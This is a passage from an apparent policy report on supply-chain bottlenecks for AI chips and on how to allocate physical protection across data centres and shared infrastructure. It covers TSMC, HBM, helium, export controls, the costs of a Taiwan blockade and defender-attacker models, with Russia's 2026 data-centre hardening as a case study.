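|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China | As long as customers need to adapt their software |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Mostly Taiwan | About four years for a new factory |
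| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel as a possible alternative | Mostly Taiwan | A year or more |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Two years or more |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Many years, as nobody else sells the machines |
| Helium | Producers in the United States, Qatar and Russia | The same countries | Weeks to months, while stocks last |
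| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | United States, Germany, Japan | Several years |
| Large transformers | Several companies | Europe, Asia, North America | Often two years or more |

Chip designs are files that a company can store in many places, so destroying a design office would do little immediate harm. Losing access to a designer's chips would be more serious. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that companies changing chip supplier have to alter their software and have it recertified, which can take a long time.

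Manufacturing is the best-known bottleneck. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62% (republished by Insurance Journal, 2026). The two sources probably define "most advanced" differently.

TSMC's projects show how long it would take to build a replacement factory. It announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. A second should follow in the second half of 2027. Equipment for a third is due to arrive in September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC has also applied for tax relief on a possible site in Texas, where building could start in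 2027 and production in 2031.

The new factories will also be less advanced than those in Taiwan. The second Arizona factory will make 3-nanometre chips, but TSMC has made more advanced 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus* reports that TSMC is working on 13 factories for leading-edge chips and packaging in Taiwan, compared with five or six overseas.

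Packaging and memory get less attention than leading-edge logic but have less spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four companies used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. Their share fell to 80–85% after TSMC expanded. By the second half of 2025, they were using almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

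If an attack destroyed half of the world's leading-edge logic production, the remaining half would still be more than four times what these four companies used. The companies could outbid phone makers for it, although moving a design to another manufacturer's factory would take time. Destroying half of HBM production would cut their AI chip output by about half, because there are few other buyers to outbid. A government that wants to protect its AI industry should therefore worry about memory and packaging at least as much as logic.

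ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which leading-edge factories use for their finest patterns. After a fire at ASML's main plant, chip factories could keep using their installed machines as long as spare parts lasted. But all new factories, including those meant to replace lost production in Taiwan, would have to wait for machines.

### How chip makers coped without Qatar's helium

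The Gulf war cut the supply of helium, which the chip industry uses. Iranian strikes halted production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas hub, at the start of March 2026. The halt removed about 30% of the world's helium supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its gas.

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and have no good substitute. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium there. In Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that an outage of more than about two weeks could force gas distributors to move equipment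 and approve new suppliers, which might take months.

Yet by late June the big chip makers had reported no serious effect on production. Helium spot prices more than doubled early in the war, but Petroni and Orru explain in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that chip makers earn enough to outbid nearly all other users. Chip makers use about a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70% of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed. They also had their own stocks and long-term contracts, and underground caverns held more helium than the industry uses in a year.

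The emergency measures created a new dependence on the United States. By July it had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026) in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Russia had restricted its exports in April, and China had temporarily banned its own. Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that the three Asian chip industries now rely too heavily on one country.

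The United States has a smaller helium reserve than it once did, having finished selling its federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024. In October 2026 the Energy Department named helium a critical material, which gives producers access to more federal financing. An official called helium a possible "single point of failure", according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

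Helium was fairly easy for the defenders to replace, because helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar once it is pure enough. Chip makers couldn't replace TSMC's packaging or SK Hynix's memory, even by paying another supplier twice as much.

### Export controls and the Yandex machines

A government can also deny chips to a rival without damaging anything. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, which has forced Chinese chip makers to use older equipment. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China.

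Chinese buyers stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before export controls on it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks in one month, for about $1.4 billion. That is enough for nearly 900,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip, a common number in recent designs. Export controls usually come with more warning than missile strikes, because governments have to draft them and consult allies, so a buyer with money can often stock up first. But a stockpile only delays the shortage, and this one would not help China make more memory.

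Export controls can also make physical attacks more damaging. After Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, the Council on Foreign Relations expected Russia to have great difficulty replacing the company's Nvidia chips. An American company that lost the same chips could order newer ones and wait in the queue, but Yandex would have had to find sellers willing to break sanctions or make do with fewer chips. Yandex says its supercomputers survived, so nobody has yet seen how long a sanctioned company would take to replace a destroyed AI cluster. Still, the case suggests that a country under sanctions has more reason than others to protect the chips it already owns.

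An attacker could stop Taiwan's chip factories without striking them, by cutting off the imported energy they depend on. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July 2026 that disrupting the island's energy supply could devastate the global economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the concern and said the supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry has an interest in reassuring TSMC's customers, but Intel would also gain if those customers moved their orders away from TSMC.

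### What losing Taiwan's chips would cost

Bloomberg Economics modelled a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a war between China and the United States. In both scenarios, the world loses all of Taiwan's chip production for a year. That removes 62% of the supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones, based on 2024 capacity.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | Down 60% | Down 75% outside China |
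| Output of cars and other goods that use older chips | Down 30% | Down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the United States and China | 50% tariffs | None |
| World GDP in the first year | Down 5.3% | Down 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion |
| US GDP | Down 3.2% | Down 6.6% |
| China's GDP | Down 8.9% | Down 11% |

In the war scenario, China also stops exporting older chips, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for them. Ports across East Asia lose capacity, and share prices fall sharply. The fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific region, and nobody uses nuclear weapons.

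The result depends heavily on the assumption that industries cut production in line with their supply of chips. If a missing chip stopped production altogether in every industry that uses them, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. If companies had large stocks, the loss would be smaller, although Bloomberg expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade. It also thinks a real blockade would probably last well under a year, and it gives both scenarios a low probability. A confidential 2022 analysis for the US chip industry estimated larger losses, with US output falling by 11% and China's by 16% if Taiwan's chips were lost, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

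These estimates cover the whole economy, and AI would probably suffer more than most industries. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes all the advanced logic in the leading American AI chips. It also does the packaging, so new data centres would start to go without chips soon after inventories ran out. Exports could take months to restart after a blockade, even if the factories survived. Replacing factories destroyed in a war would take about four years, judging by the Arizona timetable, and probably longer because every chip maker would be ordering the same machines at once.

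China would also lose heavily in both scenarios, which gives it a reason to hold back. Many people in Taiwan see the island's importance to the world economy as a protection in itself, the "silicon shield". This is one reason Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas factories can be. Each leading-edge factory in Arizona reduces the harm that a blockade of Taiwan would do to the United States, but it may also make people in Taiwan feel less safe.

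### Stolen designs and altered parts

A spy in the supply chain can steal a chip's design or the knowledge of how to make it. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. China probably has more to gain from manufacturing secrets, because a stolen design is of limited use to a country that can't make the chip.

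Tampering with products before they reach the buyer is rarer but potentially worse. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon. Israel had hidden explosives in them and secretly supplied them to the armed group Hezbollah. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described US intelligence officers intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and adding surveillance devices.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who could modify an AI chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. No such attack is publicly known, and only a leading state is likely to manage one, because it would need expert help inside one of very few factories. Power and cooling equipment is an easier target, because it comes from many more suppliers and often lets the vendor connect remotely. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration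 controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, so the shops had to throw food away. A similar attack on a data centre's cooling could shut down its chips.

### Supplier controls in the SL5 draft

The supply-chain rules in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues follow a component from the choice of supplier to its use:

1. **Choosing suppliers.** The developer keeps a list of all its suppliers, with what each provides and how risky it is. It buys from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers, and uses several suppliers for critical parts where it can.
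2. **Writing contracts.** Suppliers have to impose the same security requirements on their subcontractors, and the developer checks even more distant suppliers. Outside engineers who work on critical hardware go through the same graded vetting as its own staff.
3. **Accepting deliveries.** The developer looks for counterfeits and tests a sample of AI chips to make sure that their security features work as specified.
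4. **Using the equipment.** The developer inspects critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. The chips themselves have to detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response.

Sampling works well against careless or widespread tampering. If an attacker has altered 1% of a delivery of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If the attacker has altered only ten chips, the chance falls to about 3%. Even when the sample includes an altered chip, the tester still has to recognise it. A backdoor in the original design would be in every chip, so the tester would have no clean chip for comparison.

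The rule on multiple suppliers is weakest at the most concentrated stages. Under the draft, developers should reduce the risk in other ways where the market offers no real choice, and for leading-edge logic there is hardly any. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves secure chip makers, could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

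### Advice to US developers

The SL5 draft concentrates on chips. *Data Center Security* (2026), published in November by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises data centre developers, gives more attention to power, cooling and control systems. It recommends that a developer find out where each critical system and its software were designed, built and programmed, who services them, and who ultimately owns the vendor. It also recommends contracts that require a list of components and give the developer the right to replace a supplier.

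Attackers can also gain access through foreign investment. An investor with a board seat may be able to see technical information that isn't public, and a company that buys land next to a military base may be able to watch the base. The US government can review many such deals through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). WilmerHale advises developers to allow time for this, because a review can be long and complex. A review would not catch an investor who hides behind a company with no visible foreign connection, so developers also have to trace who ultimately owns their partners.

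For sites already in operation, WilmerHale recommends checking whether supposedly redundant systems share a vendor, firmware, substation or fibre route. It also advises operators to approve alternative suppliers in advance, keep critical spares where they can, test whether the site can run safely without vendor support, and turn off remote access by default.

Spare transformers are probably one of the better purchases on this list. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, while Epoch AI's earlier figures imply about $24 billion for the buildings and chips of a 1-gigawatt data centre. If losing a transformer would otherwise idle part of the site for two years, a spare is cheap insurance, provided the operator stores it where the same attack can't destroy both.

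### The limits of stockpiles and second sources

Stockpiling AI chips is harder to justify than stockpiling helium, because helium keeps its value while chips soon become outdated. Stockpiling components is only slightly easier to justify. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD spent $52 billion on logic, memory and packaging in 2025, so three months' supply would have cost about $13 billion. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres could afford that. But memory makers have sold out, so storing HBM would leave less for chips in use. Companies are unlikely to build large reserves before the shortage ends.

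Second sources also cost money before anyone needs them. Industry executives say chips made in the United States cost over 25% more, according to Newsmax, and buyers have been reluctant to pay. A company that pays the premium protects itself against a blockade that may never come, while its rivals spend the money on more chips, which is a good argument for public subsidies. In 2024 the US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona factories.

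A second factory is also of little use if its wafers have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's plans for Arizona include two packaging plants. Intel offers its own packaging method, EMIB, and Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) says the cost and limited capacity of TSMC's method have created an opening for competitors. Chip designers would have to adapt their products to use EMIB. They would be wise to do that before a crisis, even if they still send most of their orders to TSMC.

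### More suppliers, or more trusted ones

A second supplier protects a developer if the first can't deliver, but it is also another company that a spy could infiltrate. If each supplier independently has a 2% chance in a year of delivering a compromised part and a 10% chance of being cut off, the developer's overall risk depends on how it uses the two suppliers' products.

| Arrangement | An attacker gets in | The developer has no supply |
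|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2% | 10% |
| Two suppliers, either of which can meet the need | 4% | 1% |
| Two suppliers' devices in series, both needed | 0.04% | 19% |

With two interchangeable suppliers, the risk of a total cut-off falls to a tenth, but the risk of a compromised part almost doubles. The SL5 draft uses the arrangement in the last row for the encryption devices that link buildings. Losing either supplier leaves the developer without a complete pair, but for encryption devices the developer can easily solve this by keeping spares of both.

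AI chips can't work in series like this, because each chip has to decrypt the weights it computes with, and a compromised chip could leak them. A developer could run the same calculation on chips from two suppliers and compare the answers. That would expose some kinds of sabotage, but would double the cost and do nothing to prevent theft. Using two kinds of chip for different work would limit the damage if an attacker found a way to disable one kind.

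The choice between one supplier and several therefore depends on whether the developer is more worried about a leak or an outage. One closely inspected supplier makes sense for chips that hold the most valuable weights. A developer should prefer two for chips that serve older models, where an outage is worse than a leak. Electrical transformers don't hold weights, so buying them from several companies adds little risk, as long as the developer checks their control electronics.

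### Whether hardening data centres still matters

A blockade that stopped the supply of new AI chips would not switch off the chips already running, so spending billions on guarding data centres could still be worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May. If 5% of them broke down each year and nobody could replace them, about 86% would still be working after three years. Yandex's A100s, a type of chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, were still among Russia's most powerful AI machines in 2026.

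A halt in chip production would mainly stop the industry from growing. If the stock of chips would otherwise have doubled every year, then after one year without new chips the world would have half the computing power expected, and after two years a quarter. Developers could keep serving their current models and would still improve their methods, but they would have to take chips from other work to train much larger models.

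Each existing data centre would become more valuable if the supply of new chips stopped. If the stock of chips doubles from 20 million in a year, factories make the equivalent of New Carlisle's 818,000 H100s in about two weeks. After an attack there, Amazon would have to wait for new chips and repair the site, but it could eventually replace the chips it lost. If the factories had stopped, it could replace them only by taking chips from somebody else. An attacker who had already cut off Taiwan would therefore have more reason to strike data centres, and their owners would have more reason to protect them.

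The two kinds of attack also suit different attackers. Losing Taiwan's chip production would hurt nearly every country, including China, whereas a strike on one campus could hold back a single developer. Iran could attack Amazon's data centres in the Gulf but has no obvious way to blockade Taiwan. Whether data centres or factories most need protection depends partly on how long the competition lasts. If a race to automate AI research lasted only a few months, the chips already installed would largely decide it, so protecting data centres would matter more. Over ten years, a country with safe data centres but no new chips would fall steadily behind.

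## Which facilities to harden on a limited budget

Nobody can afford to protect every data centre, substation and chip factory against a determined state, so governments and companies have to choose which sites to harden and how much to spend on each. An attacker can see which sites are well protected and go somewhere else. Ranking sites by value, or by how often they have been attacked, and working down the list is therefore less suitable for deliberate attacks than for fires and floods.

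### How protection moves the attack

Anti-drone nets over one data centre may well send the drones to another, because attackers, unlike lightning, can choose a different target. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) describes this as a negative externality, a harm that falls on others. The more a defender spends on one location, the more likely an attack on the rest becomes. Terrorists have shifted targets in this way, attacking businesses and private individuals more often as governments protected official and military targets better.

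A record of past attacks is misleading because it shows which targets attackers preferred before anyone protected them, and protection changes that preference. Attackers can also change how much effort they make, so a defender has to predict that too (Zhuang and Bier, 2007). Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) report in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that the companies they dealt with still often confused accidents with attacks by an intelligent opponent.

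### The defender-attacker model

A defender-attacker model is a game with two moves. The defender first divides a fixed budget among the sites. The attacker sees how the budget was divided and strikes the site with the highest expected damage, which is the site's value multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. The defender tries to make that highest expected damage as low as possible.

Let *vᵢ* be the value of site *i*, *xᵢ* the amount spent on it, and *p*(*xᵢ*) the chance that an attack on it succeeds. With a budget *B*, the defender's problem is:

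- Minimise the largest value of *vᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)
- Spend no more than the budget: *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … ≤ *B*

The model assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defences. This is cautious, because if the real attacker knows less, the defender loses no more than planned. It is also plausible. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers plan attacks on real infrastructure using only public sources, and those sources often contained all the information the teams needed.

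The defender minimises the worst case by spending until all the protected sites offer the attacker the same expected damage. If one site offered more than any other, the defender could reduce the worst case by moving a little money to it from a protected site that offered less. A site whose full value is below the shared level needs no protection, because the attacker already has better targets.

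To put numbers on this, the defender has to know how much protection a given sum buys. A convenient assumption is that each extra unit of spending cuts the remaining chance of success by the same proportion, so that *p*(*x*) = e^(−*x*). One unit then leaves the attacker a 37% chance and two units leave 14%. If *L* is the level of expected damage that the protected sites share, each of them needs *xᵢ* = ln(*vᵢ*/*L*). Adding these amounts together for *m* protected sites and setting the total equal to the budget gives:

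*L* = (*v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *vₘ* × e^(−*B*))^(1/*m*)

### Three sites and a budget of 1

In this made-up example, a developer has a budget of 1 and three sites worth 100, 60 and 30. The table gives the expected damage from an attack on each site under five plans. The attacker chooses the site with the highest figure in each row.

| Plan | Spending on the three sites | Site worth 100 | Site worth 60 | Site worth 30 | Worst-case loss |
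|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Equal split | 0.33 each | 71.7 | 43.0 | 21.5 | 71.7 |
| Everything on the largest | 1, 0, 0 | 36.8 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| In proportion to value | 0.53, 0.32, 0.16 | 59.1 | 43.8 | 25.6 | 59.1 |
| Optimum | 0.76, 0.24, 0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 30 | 47.0 |

The third plan spends the whole budget on the largest site, so the attacker moves to the second site and the loss is 60. A planner who went by past attacks might well choose this plan if they were all on the largest site, expecting to lose 36.8. An equal split loses even more than the third plan, because a third of the money goes to a site that nobody would attack.

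The first 0.51 of the budget should all go to the largest site, which brings its expected damage down to 60. Money beyond that should be split between the two largest sites, and the third should get some only once the total budget passes 1.9. Each extra unit of money also reduces the worst-case loss by less as more sites need protection, from 63% with one site to 39% with two and 28% with three.

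A site that is harder to protect may deserve more money. If protection at the second site cost twice as much, the best plan would spend 0.33 there instead of 0.24, and the worst-case loss would rise to 51.0. If the defender neglected the site because protection there is poor value, the attacker would have an easy target worth 60.

The developer can also split its largest site into two sites worth 50 each. With the budget allocated optimally, this lowers the worst-case loss from 47.0 to 38.1. Achieving the same reduction without the split would take a budget of 1.42 instead of 1, or 42% more money, though this comparison leaves out the new site's fixed costs. After the split, the site worth 60 is the biggest target and should get the most protection, 0.45.

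In the same model, keeping fewer copies of the weights gives better protection against theft. Every copy is worth the same to a thief, so the defender should split the budget to make them all equally hard to steal. With a budget of 3, the thief's chance of success is 5% if there is one copy, 22% if there are two and 37% if there are three.

### Defences that are all or nothing

These results depend on the smooth curve, which some real defences don't follow. Oleksandr Olshansky, whose company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre in September 2026, told Stokel-Walker that no fire suppression system is designed for a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone. Olshansky thought real protection might require building deep underground, which is hardly realistic.

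If protecting a site costs a full unit and anything less achieves nothing, the optimal plan's split of 0.76 and 0.24 protects neither site. The defender then does best to spend everything on the largest site and accept a loss of 60. A defender therefore needs to know how much protection a given sum would buy at each site before dividing the budget.

Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators put protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets or screens over the site to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. With these partial measures, protection against small drones probably rises fairly steadily with spending, but protection against ballistic missiles does not.

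Some spending protects every site at once. In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) considers a defender who can pay for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations as well as for guarding individual sites. For data centres, the equivalent might be a radar network that warns every site in a region about drones.

In the three-site example, the first 0.51 should still go to the largest site's own defences if shared defences are less effective there. After that, two sites need protection, so a unit is better spent on shared radar if it does more than half as much for each site as a unit spent at that site. With three sites to protect, the threshold falls to a third. Shared defences therefore suit a country with many sites of similar value better than a company with one giant campus.

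Powell also considers threats that are partly deliberate and partly natural, such as bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks of disease. Backup power and spare computing capacity help after a storm as well as after an attack, whereas an anti-drone net helps only against drones. If two measures reduce the worst-case loss from an attack equally, the one that also helps with storms or accidents is better value.

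### When the operator can respond

So far each site has had a fixed value, but the damage from losing a site also depends on what the operator does next. Brown and colleagues add this as a third move. Their defender-attacker-defender model works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a protection plan, *w*, from the set *W* of plans it can afford.
2. The attacker sees the plan and chooses an attack, *x*, from the set *X*(*w*) of attacks that are still possible.
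3. The operator chooses how to run what is left of the system, *y*, from the set *Y*(*x*) of ways that still work.

The operator's costs, *cy*, include penalties for customers it can't serve. The full problem is:

min over *w* ∈ *W*, max over *x* ∈ *X*(*w*), min over *y* ∈ *Y*(*x*) of *cy*

It is easiest to read from the right. The operator responds to any attack in the way that limits the damage most, the attacker chooses the attack that does the most damage despite that response, and the defender chooses the plan that minimises the damage from that worst attack.

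Brown and colleagues tested the model on a standard test grid with 48 nodes and 69 power lines. The defender could protect eight lines and the attacker could cut four. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand cost $1,000. The worst attack cost $915,023 an hour with no protection and $421,028 an hour with the best protection plan.

A natural rule of thumb is to find the worst attack on the unprotected grid, protect all four of its targets, and use the remaining four protections as well as possible. Under this rule, the worst attack cost $538,192 an hour, 28% more than under the best plan. The best plan protected only two of the four original targets, and the worst attack against it did not hit the other two. The harm from cutting one line depended on which others were still working.

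This also undermines the ranked lists that armed forces and governments often use. A ranked list works only if the best 11 sites to protect are the best ten plus one more. That is true in the three-site example, where a bigger budget only adds to earlier protection, but it can be false when sites depend on one another. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to stationing bomb-disposal trucks. A town with one truck would put it in the centre, but a town with two might put both elsewhere. A government that protects its top ten sites this year and the next ten next year may end up with a poor set of 20.

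Which AI data centre matters most depends partly on how much of its work the operator could move elsewhere after an attack. Suppose a developer's largest site does 50 units of work for customers, a smaller site does 30 units of training, and the company has 40 units of spare capacity elsewhere that can serve customers but can't continue the training run. The developer would lose 10 units of work if the larger site went down and 30 if the smaller one did, so it should harden the smaller site first.

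The list of targets also has to include any infrastructure the sites share. If the sites worth 100 and 60 in the earlier example draw power from one substation, the substation is a target worth 160. The best split of a budget of 1 is then about 0.74 on the substation and 0.26 on the largest site, which gives a worst-case loss of 76.7. A planner who considered only the data centres would leave the substation unprotected, and the worst-case loss would be 160.

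Choosing the right parts to protect can make a system much harder to disable. Brown and colleagues studied the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a set of oil storage caverns, pumps and pipelines. They found that an attacker could stop all deliveries by destroying only the two storage sites. If the defender protected a backbone of critical parts, the attacker had to destroy at least seven others to cut the maximum output below half.

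In 2006 the group could not yet solve the three-stage model for a full-size power grid. The problem is much smaller for a company with a dozen data centres. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 sites to protect and 66 ways for an attacker to choose two to strike, which makes 14,520 combinations. A computer can try them all if someone has worked out how the company would move its work after each attack.

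### When the values are guesses

Nobody knows exactly what a data centre is worth to its owner, let alone to an attacker, and a plan optimised for the wrong values can do worse than a crude rule such as spending in proportion to estimated value. If the second site in the example is really worth 80, the plan of 0.76 and 0.24 allows a loss of 62.6. Spending in proportion to the original estimates would allow a loss of 59.1, and the best plan for the true values would allow 54.2.

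A defender who knows the range of a site's possible values can plan for the highest. If the second site might be worth anything from 60 to 80, planning for 80 keeps the worst-case loss at 54.2 whatever the true value. Planning for 60 would reduce that loss to 47.0 if the site is worth 60, but raise it to 62.6 if the site is worth 80. Brown and colleagues recommend similar tests for the attacker's resources, by solving the model for several levels of attack.

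Asking experts for numbers may give a false sense of precision. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, instead ask experts to rank some or all of the targets. Probabilistic inversion, a statistical method, then finds a range of weights for the targets' features, such as deaths or economic damage, that would produce those rankings. The results still depend on the experts' judgement, but ranking two targets is easier than saying that one is worth 100 and the other 60.

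Some attackers may choose a target for its symbolic value, as Iran's threat against Stargate UAE suggests. In the three-site example, an attacker might want the third site whatever its defences, perhaps because of the owner's name. The defender should still leave that site unprotected unless the chance of this exceeds about 44%. Below that, protecting it would add more losses at the other two sites than it would prevent at the third. The plan is therefore less sensitive to unusual attackers than it may seem, though this would not hold for a symbolic site worth 60.

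The number of strikes matters even less in this example. The best plan is still 0.76, 0.24 and 0 if the attacker can hit two sites or all three. With two strikes, its total expected loss is 94, compared with 115 for an equal split. This result depends on the exponential curve and on the sites being separate, so it wouldn't hold for a power grid.

A more serious problem is an attacker who responds to stronger defences by sending more drones. Hausken's *Choosing what to protect* models an attack's chance of success as depending on both sides' resources and how effective their technology is. The defender therefore has to compare the cost of any physical defence with the cost of overcoming it. If, to use invented prices, a net costs $1 million and the attacker can overcome it with one extra $50,000 drone, the net adds very little protection for the money.

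### Showing or hiding defences

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in a paper also called *Choosing What to Protect*, model a defender who doesn't know the attacker's preferences. They find that the defender does better if it makes its budget allocation public, whereas security staff usually want to keep their measures secret.

Visible defences can steer an attacker towards a target whose loss would harm the defender less. Suppose that losing one site would do 100 units of damage to the defender and losing another would do 20. The attacker values both equally and strikes wherever success is more likely. With their current protection, an attack has a 60% chance of success at the first site and a 90% chance at the second, so the attacker chooses the second and the expected loss is 18 units. If free guards cut the chance of success at the second site to 50%, the attacker would switch to the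 first, and the expected loss would rise to 60 units.

The defender should refuse the free guards. Bier and colleagues prove more generally that a defender sometimes prefers a site to be more vulnerable, even when making it safer would cost nothing. A government would struggle to defend this choice in public, because people work at the second site. The government would also have to be right about what the attacker wants.

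Secrecy helps more when a defence is all or nothing. If a country has two data centres worth 100 each and one battery of interceptors that can fully protect only one, an attacker who can see the battery will strike the unprotected site, and the loss is 100. If the attacker has to guess, the expected loss is 50. When the budget can be divided smoothly between sites, as in the three-site example, hiding the plan gains nothing against a clever attacker, who can work out that the two larger sites are both worth 47.0 to attack.

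Brown and colleagues found a large benefit from surprise in a model of the US border near Yuma, Arizona. Extra patrols, checkpoints and sensors that an infiltrator could see raised the chance of detection from 4% to at most 11%. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues warn that infiltrators would eventually learn the arrangement, so the defender would have to keep changing it.

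Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows which sites are easiest to attack when the attacker doesn't. Spending more on the weakest site makes it safer but may also reveal that it is weak. According to Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), Powell found a solution in which the defender divides the money as if they didn't know which sites were weakest, so the attacker can't learn anything from the spending.

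These results are compatible. A data centre operator can openly show its blast walls and spare capacity, which may persuade an attacker that a strike would achieve little, but it should hide the positions of movable defences and any list of weaknesses. Sudden construction at one site could reveal such a weakness, especially to an attacker with satellites.

### Russia's three classes

Russia had to make these choices quickly after the drone strikes of October 2026. The digital ministry set up a task force on 21 October, and within days it approved guidance for data centre operators. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that the guidance covers data centres from design to operation, whoever owns them. The table combines the classes reported by Kommersant with the building types reported by the technology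 site iXBT.

| Class | What happens if the site is lost | Preferred or permitted building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Key state functions could fail for an hour or more | Underground site or bunker |
| K2 | Economically or socially important regional or industry systems could fail for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3 | Individual organisations suffer serious losses, without large-scale effects on the state | Ordinary structure above ground |

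The classes rank sites by the harm their loss would cause, and this method can mislead when the attacker reacts. If Russia buries its K1 sites and the bunkers work, the best remaining targets will be K2 sites, which are above ground and whose loss could still bring down services across a region. The guidance partly allows for this by recommending some protection for existing sites. It takes account of the distance to borders, airfields, energy facilities and large transport hubs. It also calls for backups of critical services, which correspond to the operator's move in the three-stage model.

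Sorting the sites correctly may be harder than protecting them. The strikes on Yandex's data centres disrupted banking apps, a mobile operator and the railways, yet the centres might look like K3 sites because they belong to a private company. An official who doesn't know which services depend on a data centre can't tell how much harm its loss would do. The ministry also plans a single coordination centre to link operators with the armed forces and emergency services, which may help it learn which services depend on each site.

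The later attacks are weak evidence about whether protecting some facilities diverted attacks to others. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* reports that drones went on to attack Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region, and that operators had begun to put up nets. But most of the recommended protection was not yet in place, and experts cited by CNews expected the work to take six months to a year. Ukraine may therefore have been attacking targets it had already chosen.

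Russia is also trying to reduce the chance of attack by building data centres farther east. In November President Vladimir Putin ordered a programme to build them in coal-mining regions, starting with Kuzbass and Yakutia, CNews reports. Both are much farther from Ukraine than the sites hit in October. In a country that large, building at a distance may protect more sites per rouble than reinforcing them with concrete, though it won't protect the existing centres near Moscow.

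### What protection costs

Two figures of 5–10% for the cost of protection have circulated in Russia, neither from the ministry. CNews cites experts who expect data centres to raise their prices permanently by 5–10% on top of inflation. According to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing*, Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at KAMA FLOW, told Kommersant that even if shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections added 5–10% to the cost of building a facility, this could not be compared with losing 87% of its value and months of operation.

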